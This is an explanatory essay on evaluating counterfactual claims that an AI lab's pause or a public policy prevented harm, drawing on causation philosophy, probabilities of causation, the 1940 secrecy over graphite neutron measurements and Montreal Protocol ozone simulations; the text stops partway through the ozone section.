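# Judging claims that an AI safety policy or lab decision prevented harm

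## What it means to say that a policy prevented harm

A regulator that thinks a product is dangerous can ban it or demand changes to it. An AI company with similar worries can postpone training its next model, give a finished model to a small group first, or never release it. Officials and executives often say afterwards that such a step prevented harm, and critics often reply that nothing would have happened anyway. Both are making a counterfactual claim, which is a statement about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Nobody can observe that alternative course of events, but some of these claims still have far better support than others, and philosophers, statisticians and courts have worked for decades on how to tell which.

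### The parts of the claim

Suppose a company's new model is good at finding security flaws in software. The company holds the model back for six months while its engineers build filters against misuse, and no attack of the kind it feared takes place in that time. The head of the company then says, "Without this pause, worse would have followed," but this claim is too vague for anyone to check.

"This pause" might mean the six months of waiting, or the waiting together with the filters. If the filters prevented the harm, waiting six months without building them would achieve little. "Worse" needs to refer to a specific harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, because the overall amount of hacking rises and falls for many reasons. The claim also needs a time limit, since "no attack within six months" is much easier to defend than "no attack ever".

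Whether a policy prevented harm also depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) borrows a story from Fred Dretske in which Susan steals a bicycle from a shop and the police arrest her. They would have left her alone if she had bought the bicycle, but they would still have arrested her if she had stolen a pair of skis instead. Hitchcock argues that there is no absolute fact about whether stealing the bicycle caused the arrest. It did compared with buying the bicycle, but not compared with stealing the skis. Likewise, the pause may have prevented an attack compared with releasing the model to everyone on the first day. Compared with releasing it to two hundred vetted security firms, it may have prevented nothing, and it may have kept a useful tool from the people who repair software. Two people can agree on every fact about the pause and still disagree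 about whether it prevented harm, because they have different alternatives in mind.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm or benefit of an action relative to a stated default. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard care for a doctor's decision. For an AI policy, it might be the company's usual release process or whatever its competitors were doing that year.

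Once someone has fixed the default, they can describe a comparison world, the imagined course of events without the policy. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, sets out the standard account of how to do this, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the world that is most like ours among all the worlds where A holds. In practice that means keeping the past as it was until shortly before the decision, changing the decision, and letting events run on from there. (For larger stretches of history, where much more can go wrong, scholars have drawn up six tests for a plausible comparison world.)

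On this account, the right comparison keeps the safety test results as they were and changes only the release. A critic of the pause changes the test results too when he argues that the company would only have released the model if its tests had gone well, so an early release would have been harmless. He infers a different past from a different decision. Collins gives an example of the same mistake, in which someone says that if he had jumped out of the window just now, there would have to have been a safety net below, since he isn't crazy.

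The last imprecise part of the claim is the phrase "would have". It sounds certain, but speakers rarely can be. Someone who thinks the chance of an attack was 10% and someone who thinks it was 90% can both sincerely say the same sentence.

### The but-for test and the trouble with backups

The simplest way to decide whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Courts use this test in negligence cases, where a careless defendant has to pay only if the loss would not have occurred without the carelessness. Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, points out that controlled experiments and most statistical methods in medicine and the social sciences rely on the same idea, since they hold everything else equal and look for a difference. By this test, a policy prevented a harm if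 the harm did not occur but would have occurred without the policy.

The but-for test has trouble when there is a backup, meaning another safeguard or obstacle that would have stopped the harm if the policy had not. Philosophers first found this problem with ordinary causes. In one of Collins's examples, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test her throw did not cause the breaking, even though her rock was the one that hit the bottle.

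*Redundant causation* (McDermott 1995) gives an example of this problem for prevention. A fielder catches a cricket ball that would otherwise have hit a wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking?

In one example, a fielder catches a ball heading towards a window, but a wall behind the fielder would have stopped it anyway. There is a decent argument that the catch saved the window. The catch would obviously have saved it if there were no wall, and the wall does nothing because the ball never reaches it. Something kept the window whole, and only the fielder touched the ball. The argument against is that the wall meant the window was never in danger, so there was nothing to prevent. Hitchcock's 2003 paper relates McDermott's finding that most people start out thinking the catch did not save the window, but that the first argument can change their minds. Hitchcock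 sees no reason to trust either intuition over the other.

In "Preemptive Prevention" (2000), John Collins imagines a fielder catching a ball headed for a window and varies the backup that would have stopped the ball if the fielder had missed. People are most willing to say the fielder saved the window when the backup is a second fielder, less willing when it is a wall, and least willing when the window is on the moon and the backup is gravity. Collins attributes this to how far-fetched it would be for each backup to fail. Fielders often drop balls, balls seldom get past high walls, and no one has ever hit a ball to the moon.

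Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, adopts this explanation and concludes that both answers are legitimate. We can credit the fielder if we take seriously the chance of the ball going over the wall, but we need not if we ignore that chance. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, has a similar rule for formal models of the case. The modeller can leave out the backup's failure when it is too remote to consider seriously, and the fielder then gets no credit.

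Northcott gave groups of about forty people stories like these and asked them to rate their agreement with a causal claim from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). People tended to disagree that a fielder's catch had kept a baseball from reaching the moon, with an average rating of 5.80. In another story, two meteorites fall towards a window, and the first smashes it just before the second would have. People tended to agree that the first meteorite had caused the damage, with an average of 2.24. They judged the two stories in opposite ways, even though a backup makes the outcome certain in both. Northcott attributes the difference to how the stories are framed. He would keep the simple but-for test because it is a guide to what people can change by acting, which is why anyone wants to know about causes.

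The but-for test seems mostly right for policy decisions, but it can mislead when two safeguards protect against the same harm. In the example of the model that finds software flaws, suppose there would be a 50% chance of a serious attack within the year with no safeguards. Suppose the pause and quick repairs by software makers would each have an 80% chance of stopping such an attack, independently of each other. Either safeguard alone would cut the risk to 10%, and both together would cut it to 2%. A critic of the pause can truthfully say that the risk would have been only 10% without it because of the repairs, and a critic of spending on repairs can say the same because of the pause. If both critics get their way, the risk is 50%. The test gives the right answer about removing one safeguard while the other stays, but it misleads anyone who applies it to each safeguard separately and then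 removes both.

The example also avoids the dispute over the word "far-fetched". We can estimate the probability that the backup fails and include it in the calculation, without deciding whether its failure is a serious possibility.

### Lowered risk and prevented harm

The baseline risk, p0, is the probability that the harm occurs by a stated date in the comparison world, and p1 is the probability that it occurs by the same date with the policy in place. In the example, p0 is 10% and p1 is 2%, so the pause lowered the risk by eight percentage points, or four fifths. A policy prevented harm only if the harm would have occurred in the comparison world and did not occur in ours. When the baseline risk is low, a policy can greatly reduce it and still have prevented nothing, because the harm most probably would not have occurred anyway.

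To see why, picture a thousand versions of the coming year, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell at the start. Without the pause, the attack happens in 100 of them. With the pause, it happens in 20. Assume that the pause never brings about an attack that would not otherwise have happened, so that those 20 all lie among the original 100. Then there are 80 versions of the year in which the pause stops an attack, 900 in which there was never going to be one, and 20 in which the attack gets through. Now the year ends without an attack. That leaves 980 versions we could be living in, and in 80 of them the pause made the difference. The probability that it prevented an attack is 80 out of 980, about 8%. In symbols:

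(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

This is a special case of a formula in *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper written in 2000. The paper defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without some earlier event, given that both occurred. Here the earlier event is the policy and the later one is the absence of harm.

A pause can be worthwhile even if the probability that it prevented an attack is only 8%, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though almost every car journey would end safely without one. If a hundred companies faced the same odds and all of them paused, we would expect about two attacks instead of ten. The pauses would have prevented about eight attacks, but nobody could tell which companies' pauses had prevented them. The probability also depends on which measures are being credited. If the pause and the quick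 repairs are credited together and compared with having neither, p0 is 50%, and the probability that the pair prevented an attack is 48 out of 98, or 49%.

A rule of thumb used by some courts, described by Tian and Pearl, shows how demanding the claim is. When an exposure more than doubles the chance of an injury, judges have treated it as more probable than not that the exposure caused the injury. To pass the same test, a policy would have to more than double the chance of a good outcome. The pause raises the chance of a quiet year from 90% to 98%, far short of double. By the formula above, a policy more probably than not prevented a harm only if the baseline risk was above one half.

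All this assumes that the policy never causes the harm, and for AI policies that is open to doubt. Frustrated engineers might leave for a less careful firm during the pause. Defenders who lack the new model might miss a flaw that attackers then find by hand. Richens and colleagues show the difference this makes with a medical example. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone can't distinguish the treatments. But the second kills some people who would have lived without it, and saves more people who would have died. The share of survivors who owe their lives to the treatment is 37.5% for the first and 50% for the second.

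If we can't rule out that a policy also causes harm of this kind, the death rates or attack rates give only a range for the probability that it prevented harm. The formula above gives the lower end, 8.2%. The upper end assumes that the pause caused all 20 attacks that occur under it. The pause then prevented all 100 of the original attacks, and the probability is 100 out of 980, or 10.2%. The higher figure assumes that the pause caused some attacks as well as preventing more of them, so it doesn't show that the policy was better. In every row of the following table, the policy removes four fifths of the risk.

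| Baseline risk (p0) | Risk under the policy (p1) | Probability that it prevented a harm, if it never causes one | Upper limit, if it might cause one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 18% | 87.8% | 100% |

Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow such limits without further assumptions or data. Their proof covers events that either happen or don't, but harms from AI come in degrees, and policies can restrict a model a little or a lot. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, extend the result to causes and outcomes with any number of distinct levels and derive all the limits from a single formula.

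A second assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that companies that did not pause show the risk this company would have faced without its pause. Those companies may differ from this one in other ways. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with invented figures for a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who get the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 who do not. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, against 28 of the 1,000 who refuse it. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug killed a given patient who took it and died is at least 12.5%, and exactly that if the drug never saves anyone. But if none of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves had taken the drug, the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000 implies 28 deaths, and the refusers already account for all 28. None of the takers would have died without the drug,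 so it must have killed both who did die, which makes the probability 100%.

A company may pause because its own tests have alarmed it. If such companies would face a 30% risk of an attack without a pause, and companies that carry on face 10%, then a pause that cuts the risk to 2% has a 28% chance of having prevented an attack. Using the other companies' figure would give only 8%. But cautious companies may instead build safer models to begin with and would have faced only a 4% risk without a pause, in which case the answer is 2%. The main dispute is often over which of these is true.

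Tian and Pearl caution that using their method to forecast what a policy will do assumes that underlying conditions stay fixed in the meantime. They think this is reasonable for a patient's constitution but less so for an economy, where outside shocks keep arriving. AI looks more like the economy, because a baseline risk estimated in spring may be badly wrong by autumn.

### Substitution, delay and spillover

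Other people react to a policy, and their reactions can undo it or hide its effect. Substitution means that someone else does, releases or supplies what the policy held back. For example, the company might keep its flaw-finding model private, only for a rival to publish an equally capable one two months later, which attackers then use. The baseline risk stays the same, and the risk under the policy rises towards it. A backup also narrows the gap between the two risks, but it does so by lowering the baseline.

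A policy delays harm when the harm, or the capability behind it, still arrives but later. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of an attack by the end of the first year from 10% to 2%, but lowers the risk by the end of the third year only from 40% to 38%, because other models have caught up. If there has been no attack after three years, the probability that the pause prevented one over that period is about 3%. The pause removed four fifths of the risk by the first date but only a twentieth by the second, so a claim that gives no date can make it look very good or very bad.

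Philosophers disagree about whether postponing something counts as causing it. Hitchcock's 2003 paper describes a forest where heavy April rain prevents a fire in May, and lightning then starts one in June. Jonathan Bennett denied that the rain caused the June fire, while Lewis counts anything that substantially changes an event's timing as one of its causes. A policymaker can leave that question open and ask what people did with the extra time. Two more years are worth a lot if hospitals use them to update their software, but little otherwise.

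Spillover is an effect of the policy on the places or firms meant to serve as the untreated comparison. Suppose one country requires AI developers to test their models for misuse, and the developers, who don't want to run two versions, ship the tested model everywhere. Attacks fall in the neighbouring country as well. Anyone who compares the two countries will find no difference and may conclude that the rule did nothing. Spillover can also make the rule look more effective than it was, if attackers move their operations next door. This problem can affect every method that compares places, including synthetic control, which compares the country with the policy to a weighted mix of countries without one.

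### Two opposite errors

One year without harm is weak evidence that a policy worked, though its supporters may credit the policy. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two views of a company's pause: that it cut the year's risk of harm from 10% to 2%, or that it had no effect. A year without harm has a 98% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, so after such a year she should be 52% confident that the pause worked. If twenty companies paused with the same risks, independent of one another, the chance that none of them caused harm that year would be 67% on the first view and 12% on the second. If none did, she should be about 85% confident that pauses work.

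A quiet year is equally weak evidence for critics who dismiss the policy on the grounds that nothing happened, so there was never any danger. Suppose the observer accepts that the pause removed four fifths of the risk, but doesn't know whether the original risk was 10% or 50%. With the pause in place, the chance of a quiet year was 98% if the original risk was 10% and 90% if it was 50%. If she starts at even odds, a quiet year moves her to 52% in favour of the smaller risk, the same small shift as before. To learn more, both critics and defenders need evidence about the danger itself, such as what the model could do in tests before the pause and what happened to companies that went ahead.

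## The graphite measurement that physicists kept secret in 1940

Evidence about a danger sometimes turns up decades later in the other side's files. In 1940 physicists at Columbia University in New York withheld a graphite measurement so that Germany could not use it. At the end of the war an American mission collected 394 of the German project's secret papers. Historians can now use these papers to trace what the Germans knew, almost month by month, and test the popular claim that publishing the measurement would have given them a working nuclear reactor.

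### What the Columbia group withheld

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average one of those splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, as it does in a reactor. In natural uranium this works only if a material called a moderator slows the neutrons first. A moderator has to be made of light atoms and absorb few neutrons. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen and was very scarce. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a cross-section, usually given in millibarns for carbon. A lower cross-section means a better moderator.

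Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about chain reactions years before most of his colleagues. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he put the idea to Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that publishing was basic to scientific morality.

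Szilard kept trying, and in March 1939 Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay a paper showing that fission releases neutrons. British physicists promised to support the scheme. But this first attempt at secrecy failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published a similar result and would not join. Joliot and his colleagues doubted that everyone would stick to such a pact, and they thought papers circulating privately in four countries would reach Germany anyway.

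In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson used four tons of graphite to measure how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons. They got 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor look possible. According to the Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, 1945), the Columbia physicists had concluded by June that graphite and uranium probably offered the easiest route to a chain reaction. Szilard again asked Fermi for secrecy. By Szilard's account Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard, and this time the figure stayed out of the journals.

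### What the Germans measured

In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known theorist in the German project, had estimated carbon's neutron absorption at 3 millibarns, the same figure Columbia measured four months later. He was unsure whether the figure was good enough, and in April 1940 his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor could not multiply neutrons if the true figure was 7.8 millibarns or more.

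In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, tested graphite from Siemens, probably the purest carbon that anyone made in large quantities. They put a neutron source in the middle of a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across and lowered the sphere into water. They calculated an absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns from the way the neutrons spread. To measure the impurities' share, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash, which accounted for only about 1.7 millibarns. They attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself and concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly serve as a moderator.

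They were wrong about carbon, and *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) explains why. A boron atom absorbs neutrons about 250,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, and the Siemens graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms. When Bothe burned the graphite, much of the boron escaped as gas, so the ash made the graphite seem purer than it was. He had also copied a slightly wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated his results by about a fifth. With both corrections, the Siemens graphite had an absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, of which pure carbon accounts for 3.15.

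The German project continued with heavy water from a plant in Norway. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, in Physics Today, describes the project's last experiment, in which Heisenberg's team hung 664 uranium cubes in a tank of heavy water. The reaction never became self-sustaining.

### Would publication have changed this?

The usual argument for secrecy is that Germany gave up on graphite because of a bad measurement, which a good measurement from Columbia would have corrected. In an interview that Park and colleagues quote, the historian Richard Rhodes said the measurement "may have diverted the German bomb program".

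The German papers give this argument some support. In March 1940 Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron. In June Bothe wrote that it would be worth building a test machine from uranium oxide and carbon, and suggested Joos's method for making the carbon pure. Seven months later he dropped the idea because he thought carbon itself was the problem. A published American figure of 3.0 would have given him a strong reason to doubt that.

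Americans also heard that pure graphite was out of reach. In early 1941 the National Carbon Company told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to undertake. The Americans persisted and had the graphite within two years. After the war a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite "for scientific purposes" at any time, if anyone had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably right, and blamed the authorities for not looking into it.

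The case against the claim begins with Hanle's work. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, Hanle reported that boron might explain the result, and he guessed correctly that some of it had escaped during burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed the amount to six to eight parts per million. Army officials also knew about the boron. In their February 1942 review of the project, they acknowledged that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's figure, but they rejected graphite because it was "practically impossible" to make carbon any purer. Accounts in which the army rejected pure graphite as too expensive understate its objection. Bothe apparently never saw Hanle's results, but the people making the decision knew of them. The historian Mark Walker warned long ago against taking Heisenberg's version of events at face value.

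Park and colleagues think the army was right about the graphite it could get. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, and only petroleum coke yields very pure graphite by the ton. Siemens used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, then relied increasingly on coke made from coal. Even coal coke was scarce, because the steel industry needed it. Hotter furnaces would not have solved the problem, because they drive off most of the metals but leave nearly all the boron.

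The American graphites were purer from the start. In this table, the boron equivalent is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities together. The corrected figures are Park and colleagues' recalculations with modern data.

| Graphite | Ash (% of mass) | Absorption, wartime figure (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Boron equivalent, corrected (parts per million) |
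|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.092 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 0.075 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite | 0.053 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, reactor grade | 0.030 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania. While looking for better electrodes, Speer had found that coke from a nearby oil company was unusually pure. In May 1942 a test pile with Speer's graphite came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave National Carbon's graphite work the highest priority, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago started on 2 December.

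The evidence about the neutron measurements is very strong, because Park and colleagues simulated Bothe's sphere and reproduced his data almost exactly. The evidence about coke is weaker, because few of Siemens's internal records are available. The best remaining argument that publication would have mattered relies on Joos's proposal to make carbon from sugar, but he proposed making a few kilograms, and the Chicago reactor used about 350 tons of graphite.

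### Six tests for a comparison world

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, proposed six tests for claims like this one. They were concerned that a clever writer can make almost any alternative history sound plausible.

The claim needs **a clear antecedent and consequent**, so the writer has to state what changes and what follows. The graphite claim usually fails here because people switch between talking about a reactor and talking about a bomb. A reactor can make plutonium for bombs, but that takes further steps that the Germans may not have been close to. Bethe (2000) concludes in *The German Uranium Project*, from the recorded conversations of captured German physicists, that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a bomb's critical mass even in 1945. A version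 clear enough to pass is that if Anderson and Fermi had published their figure in mid-1940, German physicists would have had a self-sustaining graphite reactor before the war in Europe ended in May 1945.

**Logical consistency.** The assumptions linking the change to the outcome have to be compatible with each other and with the change. Anderson and Fermi had considered only water vapour and air as possible impurities, so their paper could not have told the Germans what was wrong with the German graphite, as some defenders of secrecy assume it would have. Their excellent figure was also probably a lucky result of experimental errors, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The claim is still possible in a weaker form, in which the American figure makes Bothe suspicious and he finds the boron himself.

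Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a comparison world should change as little of known history as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives a failed assassination attempt as an example of a change that is easy to imagine, and contrasts such cases with "miracle" counterfactuals, in which the writer can change anything. Publication of the graphite measurement easily meets this standard, because Fermi wanted to publish and the paper would probably have come out if Pegram had agreed with him.

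Even if the measurement had been published, Germany would have needed hundreds of tons of clean graphite to build the reactor while its steel industry was short of coke. The army would also have had to keep backing a project that it judged in early 1942 would not be decisive for the war. A defender who assumes a new source of coke and different war priorities has changed far more than one decision at Columbia, and a reader who checks only that decision would miss the other changes.

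**Fit with established theory.** The relevant theory is physics, so this test is unusually strict. At 7.7 millibarns, Siemens graphite was just below Höcker's limit of 7.8, so even by the German project's own calculations it would barely have multiplied neutrons. A former student of Bothe showed in 1980 that a reactor built from it would have had to be impractically larger than the one in Chicago. The chlorine gas method that eventually removed boron from graphite dates from 1947. The claim fails unless the Germans would have found another material, such as carbon from sugar, and produced it on an industrial scale.

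**Fit with statistical regularities.** There are very few cases to compare. Physicists in at least five countries were studying chain reactions in 1939 and 1940, and only the United States had a reactor before the war in Europe ended. The countries also differed in many other ways, including whether Germany had invaded them. Germany worked for years with heavy water, a better moderator than graphite, and still did not build a working reactor. This is the closest thing to a useful comparison, and it counts a little against the claim, but it is a single case.

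If the assumptions behind the claim are right, evidence for them should also appear outside the event in dispute. There is good evidence for one of them, that German physicists read foreign papers and acted on them. Joos and Hanle proposed a chain-reacting "uranium machine" in April 1939, a month after the French paper on neutrons. Even Bothe's scattering error came from a figure that Columbia had published in 1935.

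Another assumption is that the Germans lacked only the right number, but the number alone did not get the Americans far. Ten months after measuring it, they still had no reactor in sight, and in February 1941 Szilard wrote in a funding request that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. The American project took off after it found clean coke. The low figure also appeared in a German journal in 1942, when Kurt Diebner, a physicist in the German project, printed 3 millibarns by mistake and credited it to Bothe. The Germans did not go back to graphite, though this is weak evidence because they had largely settled on heavy water by then.

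The early parts of the claim hold up, but the graphite step does not, because a shortage of clean coke would probably have stopped a German graphite reactor whatever Columbia did. The Germans would also have had to complete four steps: read the paper, believe it over their own measurement, get the graphite, and get enough uranium and time to finish. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 41%. If the chance of getting the graphite is only 10%, the total falls to about 5%. Both figures are below the one-half baseline risk that the claim needs, and no reasonable set of numbers reaches it.

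Szilard's advice was still sensible. He did not know about the boron in Siemens's graphite, and keeping quiet was a minor burden for Columbia compared with even a small chance of a German reactor. But the fact that the precaution was sensible does not show that it won the race.

### How strict should the tests be?

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Tetlock and Belkin's book, has argued that no one, historians included, can explain a single event by sticking to what happened. A researcher with a hundred cases can compare those that had the supposed cause with those that did not, but a researcher with only one has to imagine that case without the cause.

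Park and colleagues also make a counterfactual claim. When they argue that poor coke kept Germany from building a graphite reactor, they imply that better coke would have given it a much better chance. This claim deserves the same treatment as the one about secrecy, and it does rather well. If Siemens had somehow had coke as clean as Speer's and Columbia had still kept quiet, Bothe's sphere would have given about 5.5 millibarns, even with his scattering error. That is comfortably below Höcker's limit, so Bothe would have had no reason to reject carbon. Publication alone would not have removed the obstacle of impure coke. The coke claim does need a larger change to history, since Germany would have had to get better coke from somewhere, but far fewer things would have to go right afterwards.

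Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, accepts that such comparisons are unavoidable but considers many of the tests social scientists have proposed unrealistic and too restrictive. He thinks factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Historians seldom find a document that proves why a leader acted, so they infer motives from the leader's character, past behaviour and circumstances. Since they accept such inferences in ordinary history, it would be odd to reject them for events that nearly happened. He proposes eight criteria of his own for comparison worlds that could plausibly have come about.

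One of his examples shows how much people can learn without statistics. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of counterintelligence experts how it might have caught him earlier. The team imagined various procedures and asked which would have exposed him. They could answer with some precision because they knew a great deal about Ames and how his handlers worked. Tetlock and Belkin's statistical test would add little to an inquiry like that.

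Lebow seems right about the statistical test, which has almost no data to draw on in the graphite case either. It would be unreasonable to reject a claim for failing a test that no claim about a unique event could pass. But it would be just as wrong to drop the theory test, which was the most informative one here because the physics of neutron absorption is so well established. Theories of how governments or companies would have behaved are rarely that solid, so failing the theory test should count less against claims that depend on them.

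Levy worries about the opposite danger, that people will make up whatever alternative history suits them, which he calls "counterfactuals of convenience". The Roman historian Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, and some scholars read this as a veiled political criticism of Livy's own time. Levy recommends keeping the changes small and the predictions short-term, and testing each claim explicitly against competing ones. He also recommends asking whether other people's reactions might have returned history to its original course. In the graphite case, the Allies attacked the Norwegian heavy water plant and would very likely have attacked a German graphite reactor too.

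The story of Bothe's mistake was convenient for Heisenberg. In 1947 he wrote vaguely that the failure with graphite might have come from overlooked impurities or flaws in the theory. In 1967 he told an interviewer that Bothe's experiment was wrong because of air between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% of air would have raised the figure for the Siemens graphite from 7.7 millibarns to 17.7, which is still far from what Bothe found. Heisenberg did not mention that he and Bothe had used the same wrong scattering value. The American version is also convenient, because it presents a disputed act of secrecy as decisive.

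### Experts with a theory to protect

Most people who judge such claims are less directly involved than Heisenberg was, but they aren't necessarily neutral. Tetlock tested this on professional observers of world politics in a 1998 article, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense*. He gave them scenarios in which a small change nearly sent history down a different path, and compared their reactions with their theoretical views.

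In one study of scenarios about the past, experts tended to reject a near miss when it threatened their favourite explanation of the outcome. For instance, someone who believes that nuclear weapons made the Cold War stable has a reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war. Tetlock called this response "I was not almost wrong".

The other study concerned forecasts the experts had made themselves. When a prediction failed, they accepted near misses much more readily, and argued that the outcome they had predicted almost happened. A forecaster who had expected Canada to break up could claim to have been almost right, because Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting to leave in 1995. In both studies the pattern was strongest among experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions. Whether they found a near miss plausible depended partly on whose side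 it helped.

Each reaction can be reasonable on its own. A good theory should make people sceptical of stories that contradict it, and sometimes an outcome really was close. The problem is that the same person demands more evidence for one near miss than for another, and probably doesn't notice.

Tetlock and Lebow found that the wording of the question also affects the answer. They asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. These questions are equivalent, because an expert who thinks peace was 80% likely on a given day should think a violent ending was 20% likely. But the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when asked about the violent endings, even though both questions were in the same questionnaire.

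Knowing an outcome also distorts judgment. Levy summarises research showing that once people know what happened, they remember it as having been more likely than they would have said beforehand. Thinking through other ways events could have gone reduces this effect somewhat.

Anyone deciding whether a safety policy prevented harm should expect all of these problems, especially when a reputation or a budget is at stake. A company head who withheld an AI model or an official who issued a ban has a motive to find the near miss plausible, while a competitor or critic who mocked the decision has a motive to find it absurd. Lebow gives a political example. Former members of the Kennedy administration maintained, without evidence, that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been tougher beforehand. The idea shaped later decisions, including the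 intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested instead that Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve.

It helps to ask a judge how likely the harm was without the policy and how likely a harmless outcome was without it, then check that the answers add up to 100%. It also helps to have the judge apply the same standard to a near miss that would embarrass their own side. But the best protection is evidence from before anyone knew the outcome. The most useful documents in the graphite case are reports that Joos, Bothe and Hanle wrote between 1940 and 1942, when they were trying to build a reactor and had no failure to explain. Heisenberg's recollections from 1947 and 1967, the source of much of the popular story, are far less reliable.

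## The Montreal Protocol and ozone loss

The physics behind the claim that the Montreal Protocol saved the ozone layer is excellent, unlike the popular story about graphite, which fails mainly on its physics. The open question is what governments and chemical companies would have done without the treaty.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift more than ten kilometres up into the stratosphere, where UV light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could thin the ozone layer in this way. In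 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit production of CFCs and similar chemicals, and later amendments tightened the limits until nearly all production stopped.

### Simulating the world without controls

Atmospheric scientists test the claim by simulating what they call the "world avoided". They assume that production of the chemicals keeps growing at a fixed rate and work out how much would build up in the air. They run a model of the atmosphere with those amounts, run it again with the amounts they expect under the treaty, and compare the two. (Forecasters have modelled an AI company's training delay in a broadly similar way.)

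The model has to calculate chemistry, temperature and winds together, because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Losing ozone cools the air and shifts the winds, which changes how fast the remaining ozone breaks down. An earlier simulation, from 1996, used fixed winds, so the researchers stopped it once ozone loss reached 10%.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which production of eleven ozone-depleting chemicals grows by 3% a year from 1974. Compared with 1980, that world has lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Shortly before 2040, the global average falls below 220 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead), the level scientists usually use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of the UV light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

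In the simulation, ozone also collapses over the tropics. The amount in the lower stratosphere there declines only slowly until the early 2050s, then falls almost to zero within about six years. The air cools gradually, and once it falls below about minus 73°C, chlorine reacts much faster on the surface of tiny particles. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cools further and the loss speeds up.

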